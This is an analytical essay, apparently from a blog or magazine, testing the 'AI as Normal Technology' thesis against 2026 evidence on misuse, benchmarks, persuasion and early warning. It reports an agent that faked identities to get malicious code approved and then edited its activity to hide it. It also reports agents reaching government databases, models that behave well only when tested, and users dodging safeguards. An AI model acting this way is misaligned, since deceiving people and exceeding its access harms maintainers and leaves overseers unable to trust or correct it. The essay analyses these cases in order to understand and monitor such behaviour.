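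Experts disagree about how worried to be. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five biological cases, three of them involving viruses. In *Anthropic Park 2*, the virologist Wain-Hobson stresses that the users in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards, which he thinks conscientious researchers would not do. People might also hide their identities for less sinister reasons, such as living in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services. Another virologist, Marc Eloit, said people could have done everything he saw in the report without AI. But he accepted that AI lets more people do such work, and he thought there was a very real risk that AI would discover new ways to make viruses more dangerous.

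#### The same AI can speed up countermeasures

Defenders can use AI too. A writer in Persuasion argues that if AI could design a deadly virus, it could also help scientists quickly develop a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine that protected against natural diseases as well. Banning the technology would mean giving up both kinds of vaccine. The writer adds that engineered viruses would be a danger even without AI.

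This is a strong reason not to stop AI research in biology. But treating it as a reason to feel safe conflicts with the theory in "AI as Normal Technology" that diffusion takes much longer than invention. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, and most people waited even longer for a dose. AI could have saved very little of this time by designing the vaccine faster. It might shorten trials or improve manufacturing, but factories still have to make the doses and people have to agree to take them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whom Wain-Hobson quotes, worries about these steps, citing America's reliance on foreign raw materials for drugs and vaccines and falling trust in its public health institutions.

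An attacker does not have to wait for broad adoption. A contagious disease spreads without help from organisations, but every stage of the response depends on them.

### Why misuse falls inside the thesis

"AI as Normal Technology" analyses misuse as one of four catastrophic risks and recommends a policy for dealing with it. The paper excludes military AI from its thesis, but not misuse, so an attack in which a few people used AI to kill thousands would fall within the thesis's scope. Its authors could reply that governments had not followed their advice, which may well be true.

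Advice offers little protection if governments do not follow it. The forecast of a manageable future in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on institutions building defences in time, and the paper gives little reason to expect this for biological attacks. Its argument is strongest for ordinary cybercrime, where defenders can survive many failures and learn from them. It is weaker for a destructive worm and weakest for a contagious pathogen.

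Restricting access to models would not solve this by itself, for the reasons "AI as Normal Technology" gives, but it could help if defenders used the delay. Open models would catch up in a few months, which is long enough to patch a browser but much too short to build vaccine factories or get every supplier to screen its orders. Governments would have to start that work before they know how much AI helps an attacker.

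## Whether anyone would know in time that the thesis had failed

Governments have little reason to pay for expensive defences until they see a sign that the defences are needed. Narayanan and Kapoor have named conditions under which their thesis would fail, but these help only if people can tell that the conditions are being met while there is still time to act.

Narayanan has discussed what he would accept as a sign that the thesis had failed. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation Asterisk published in April 2025, he and Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy on AI, looked for observations that would tell their views apart. Cotra thinks the danger could come within a few years and with little warning.

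### Why the authors set benchmark scores aside

In their joint statement in Asterisk, both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought the same of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games meant to test general reasoning.

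Narayanan and Kapoor would not take even perfect benchmark scores as a sign that their thesis had failed, because they think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a Metaculus forecasting question about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science, and a machine could pass such an exam without being able to do a physicist's job. AI 2027 also acknowledges a gap between scores and usefulness, but treats it as smaller. It uses a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close companies are to automating their own research.

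A critic could accuse the authors of shielding their thesis from evidence, because they discount both record scores and single breakthroughs in advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that the core of the thesis strikes many readers as almost tautological. One reader of the joint statement asked both camps which observations in the next two or three years would most change their minds.

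The authors reply that the thesis is about impact, so evidence about capability alone cannot refute it. Narayanan told Mounk that many technology leaders predict an end to human labour "just because numbers are going up on the charts". The guide illustrates how far capability and impact can diverge with a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later of AI 2027, about what 2026 would look like. The authors call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say he got the social effects wrong, which he has conceded. Narayanan also told Cotra that a claim can be testable without being precise enough for a Metaculus question, though testing it takes more work and some human judgement.

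There is a simpler reason why benchmark scores cannot settle the dispute. Evidence favours one view over another only if one of them made that evidence more likely:

Odds on AI 2027 after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if AI 2027 is right) / P(evidence if the thesis is right)

If both camps gave a 90% chance that AI would saturate the benchmarks, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

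The reply is sound, but effects on society come after capabilities, so people who wait for those effects will learn late that the thesis is wrong. The delay is tolerable for jobs, because a government that sees unemployment rising faster than the authors expected can still change course, but the first clear effect of a catastrophic risk might be the catastrophe itself.

The authors' broadest condition for the thesis failing, strong AGI within a decade, is also hard to observe. They say in the guide that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards, partly because the concept is so imprecise. The joint statement defines strong AGI more strictly, and a system that met that definition would be hard to miss once a company sold it. If the company used it only internally, outsiders could argue for a long time about whether it existed.

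### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test. The predictions would fail if AI meaningfully outperformed trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in both.

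Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing the prediction about persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI had already beaten laypeople and elite competitive debaters at changing attitudes, so the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for charity.

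The canvassers were trained and the margin is large, but the experiment did not test whether people could be persuaded to act against their self-interest, because they gave up nothing by changing an opinion. The authors had also objected to charity as a test a year earlier, when they discussed an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus and pointed out that people often donate voluntarily. They therefore did not invent the exception after seeing the result. The contest also took place in text, which may suit a machine better than people who talk for a living.

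Still, the result weakens the reasoning behind the prediction. If professionals were near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have done almost twice as well. The authors could say that people resist harmful requests so strongly that extra skill makes little difference. That may be true, but they would need separate evidence for it.

A direct test is difficult because researchers cannot ethically talk people into serious harm. They could ask for something costly that helps nobody the person cares about, such as giving the bonus to a large company. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an accidental test, in which an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute created several fake identities to get a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Approving it would have been against the maintainer's interests, so this fits the prediction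 better than a donation does. But the agent relied on lying about who was asking, and nobody had a human fraudster try the same thing for comparison.

The forecasting prediction is still open. On the trend that oliviahelens cites, language models had yet to match superforecasters in 2026, and even matching them would not refute the prediction. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems forecast alongside people. A clear win for AI there would count against the prediction if the questions were about geopolitics and the people were a trained team with simple software, but not if the people were untrained individuals or the questions were about company earnings.

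A small lead would also take a long time to detect. Suppose AI's average squared error is 0.01 lower than the human team's, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The lead would reach twice its standard error after (2 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 900 questions, which would take more than two years at 100 geopolitical questions a quarter. A lead of 0.03 would need only 100 questions, so people would quickly notice if AI dominated forecasting as it dominates chess.

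The guide adds that better AI can also make human forecasters better, which complicates the comparison. Allowing for this is reasonable as long as the humans use simple tools, as the 2025 prediction specifies. If they could use the system they were competing against, they could copy its answers and never do much worse than it, so the prediction could not fail. Anyone who tests the prediction should therefore hold the authors to its original wording.

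### An assistant that works out of the box

Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, sending emails and booking flights well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be a big shift. Developers had expected such agents soon after GPT-4 came out, but ran into unreliability, high costs and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent. If they overcame all these obstacles within a year or two, even for one application, he would significantly change his evaluation.

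The two years end in December 2026, and Narayanan set no standard beyond people wanting to use the assistant. Many people might want one that occasionally booked the wrong flight, since they already put up with plenty of unreliable tools. The joint statement uses a stricter standard, comparing AI to a human travel agent, who doesn't book you to London by accident when you ask for Paris. Neither camp would be very surprised if AI still made such mistakes at the end of 2029. In a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and Kapoor were still measuring the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably.

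If the assistant doesn't arrive in time, that will only weakly support the thesis. Suppose a believer in the thesis gave the assistant a 5% chance of arriving in time and a believer in AI 2027 gave it 25%. Its arrival would multiply the odds in favour of AI 2027 by five, while its absence would multiply them by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.8.

Cotra and Narayanan discussed several other signs that he would take seriously. Most of them would probably appear first inside an AI company.

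| Sign | What it would cast doubt on | Who would probably see it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on games or simulations carries over to messy real tasks | The claim that AI has to learn through slow practice in the real world | AI companies |
| AI learns to draft a good legal complaint by talking to a client, almost entirely in a laboratory | The same claim | AI companies |
| An agent can reliably plan a wedding, however slowly and expensively | The expectation that reliability will take many years | The agent's developers |
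| AI companies let AI lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums | The expectation that the rest of the world will feel the impact gradually | The companies' staff |
| Better AI helps hackers more than defenders | The view that no level of capability calls for a brake | Security specialists |

Two of these signs have partly appeared. Anthropic's figures for AI-led research point towards the fourth sign, which Narayanan said would be "really strong evidence", but the figures cover research and development, not purchasing or money. As for the last sign, the authors now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance between attack and defence.

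But nobody seems to measure that balance properly. Narayanan's model for measuring it is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Automated systems had to attack each other and defend themselves within seconds, and each defender had to secure a whole complex system. The competition ended in 2016, and as far as he knew in 2025, nobody had repeated it.

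### The continuity hypothesis

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that signs of danger will appear before serious harm, based on what it calls the continuity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, AI systems show dangerous behaviour while they are still too weak and clumsy to do much damage, which gives people time to improve their defences as the systems improve.

Narayanan gave Cotra three reasons to believe that progress will be continuous. First, he thinks it is continuous by default. Second, he thinks people can make it more continuous by measuring the right things and by letting weaker models spread, so that society builds up something like an immune system. On this view, a safety measure that prevents every small failure could leave the world unprepared for the first large one. Third, he said policymakers would be in a very bad position without continuity, because a government would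 have to take costly measures against a danger it could not observe, as if aliens might land tomorrow.

That last reason explains why a policymaker should hope for continuity, but it isn't evidence that continuity will hold. The idea that people can create continuity is more useful, because it gives companies and governments something to do. It also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Narayanan said that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement. He may be right, but by that reasoning even a disaster without warning would not count against the hypothesis.

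Cotra also asked Narayanan about a late warning, such as a randomised trial finding that AI could already talk secondary-school students through making smallpox. He hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger growing, and he would rather tighten the screening of materials than stop AI development. But he accepted that some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and open models were well behind the best private ones. If open models were close behind, attackers would have the capability anyway. He and Kapoor now estimate that open models trail by a few months at most, so a pause might achieve little by the time the trial's results came out.

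### How quickly the warnings of 2026 arrived

In September 2026, the authors argued that the year's loss-of-control incidents supported the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour had become public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public had reacted fiercely. The authors left open whether companies would behave differently as a result, and said the answer would test how useful their framework is.

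The AI Security Institute's test is good evidence for people in AI safety, who have feared this kind of deception for years. When someone pointed out that an AI agent's code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a fresh identity. The institute said it had never seen such clear deception in the real world without specific prompting. Safety researchers can now study the behaviour in a system that was caught.

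But people can count only the incidents they discover. Suppose that agents cause 100 incidents, 80 of them clumsy and 20 skilfully hidden, and that people discover 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the hidden ones. They would know of 72 clumsy incidents and two hidden ones, so about 97% of the known incidents would be clumsy, even though a fifth of all incidents were skilfully hidden. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that some agents give themselves away early, but they are poor evidence that all agents do.

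Even the clumsy agents went unnoticed for some time. Transformer reported in August that people had taken at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour in every known case, and weeks or months in some. The public found out even later. Higgins (2026) writes in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI spent two weeks in September reporting incidents from the previous few months, including some in which its agents had accessed Australian and American government databases. Higgins doubts that OpenAI had restricted the agents from doing this. If he is right, the incidents are more a warning about the company's precautions than about agents learning to defeat them.

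A delay of a few months in learning about an incident matters if agents improve quickly. Suppose the length of attack an agent can sustain doubles every four months. If a government hears about an incident three months late, the newest agents can already sustain attacks about 1.7 times as long, and after a year's delay, eight times as long. The government would be preparing for much weaker agents than those companies were already testing.

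The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in one week in September, announced a new system for disclosing them, and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for a slowdown.

It is less clear that the incidents caused the public alarm. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect, traces the debate to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and notes that his claims were not new. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, names both the resignation and the attack on Hugging Face as triggers. By his count, safety concerns have dominated discussion of AI about once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The continuity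 hypothesis can only be relied on for protection if public concern responds to what AI systems do. Concern that depends on a researcher's widely read post could just as easily come too late or fade before the next incident.

### Progress that a company keeps to itself

An attack has a victim outside the company who may notice it and speak up, but a company that secretly used AI to improve AI might give outsiders nothing to notice. This is why the joint statement in Asterisk warns that rapid, secret gains could be catastrophic. Its authors want the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities, the rules companies try to instil in their models, their methods of alignment and control, and safety incidents.

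Cotra described to Narayanan how this could happen without complete secrecy. A company would release enough products to keep investors interested while putting most of its effort into speeding up AI and hardware research. It would not bother to build a great personal assistant, because that would be much easier once the research had succeeded. The assistant that would have changed Narayanan's mind would be missing because the company was succeeding at something more dangerous.

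Narayanan believes that AI has to do much of its learning through deployment, so a company that developed it in secret would fall behind its rivals. He therefore considers such a project unlikely. If he is wrong, outsiders would lose their best source of warnings just when they needed it. He told Cotra that he would support transparency rules that could reveal a secret project, and noted that they would restrict freedom much less than a ban on open models.

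Cotra wanted to see the companies' own trials of how much AI speeds up their staff, along with logs and surveys of how they use it. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, she also called for better early warning systems and a plan to use AI labour on the problems that AI creates. Records like these could show that a company was handing more and more decisions to AI, even if it had released nothing new. They would be less useful for predicting whether the research was about to accelerate, and a company determined to hide its progress could falsify them unless auditors checked.

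### What HAL and CRUX can detect

Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to build an early warning system from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which started as a better way to run benchmarks on AI agents. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announced the plan in September 2025. The system would identify when agents had crossed the capability thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these thresholds as necessary for such effects but not always sufficient, so crossing one would test their claims about slow institutions much more severely without refuting them.

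In April 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and many co-authors introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. Such evaluations can expose exaggerated claims as well as dangers. In May, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined a claim that Google's agents had built an operating system for $916, and used the example to argue for independent evaluation.

Long tasks are expensive, so evaluators can usually attempt only a few. If an agent fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with that success rate would be useless to an employer who wants a dependable assistant, but an attacker who could make five attempts would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. A project that looks for reliable performance is therefore well suited to testing the claims "AI as Normal Technology" makes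 about the economy. To warn of misuse, its evaluators would have to pay as much attention to rare successes.

A bigger obstacle is that outside evaluators can test only the models that companies let them use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included a model that OpenAI had not released, and Narayanan and Kapoor could not use Anthropic's strongest model in their own study of AI research agents. HAL and CRUX could not detect a secret project unless the company running it cooperated.

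Evaluators also have to guess which dangers to look for. The authors say in the guide that AI companions and the delusions known as "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. Choosing better tasks would not help with a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

The two camps have also promised shared metrics to show whose forecast is coming true. These would be most useful if each camp stated in advance how likely it considered each result, and if outsiders could check the results. The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If both camps expect much the same events over the next few years, those events cannot show which camp is right. According to AI 2027, the two futures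 diverge when AI automates AI research, and the staff of the company doing it would be the first able to see that.
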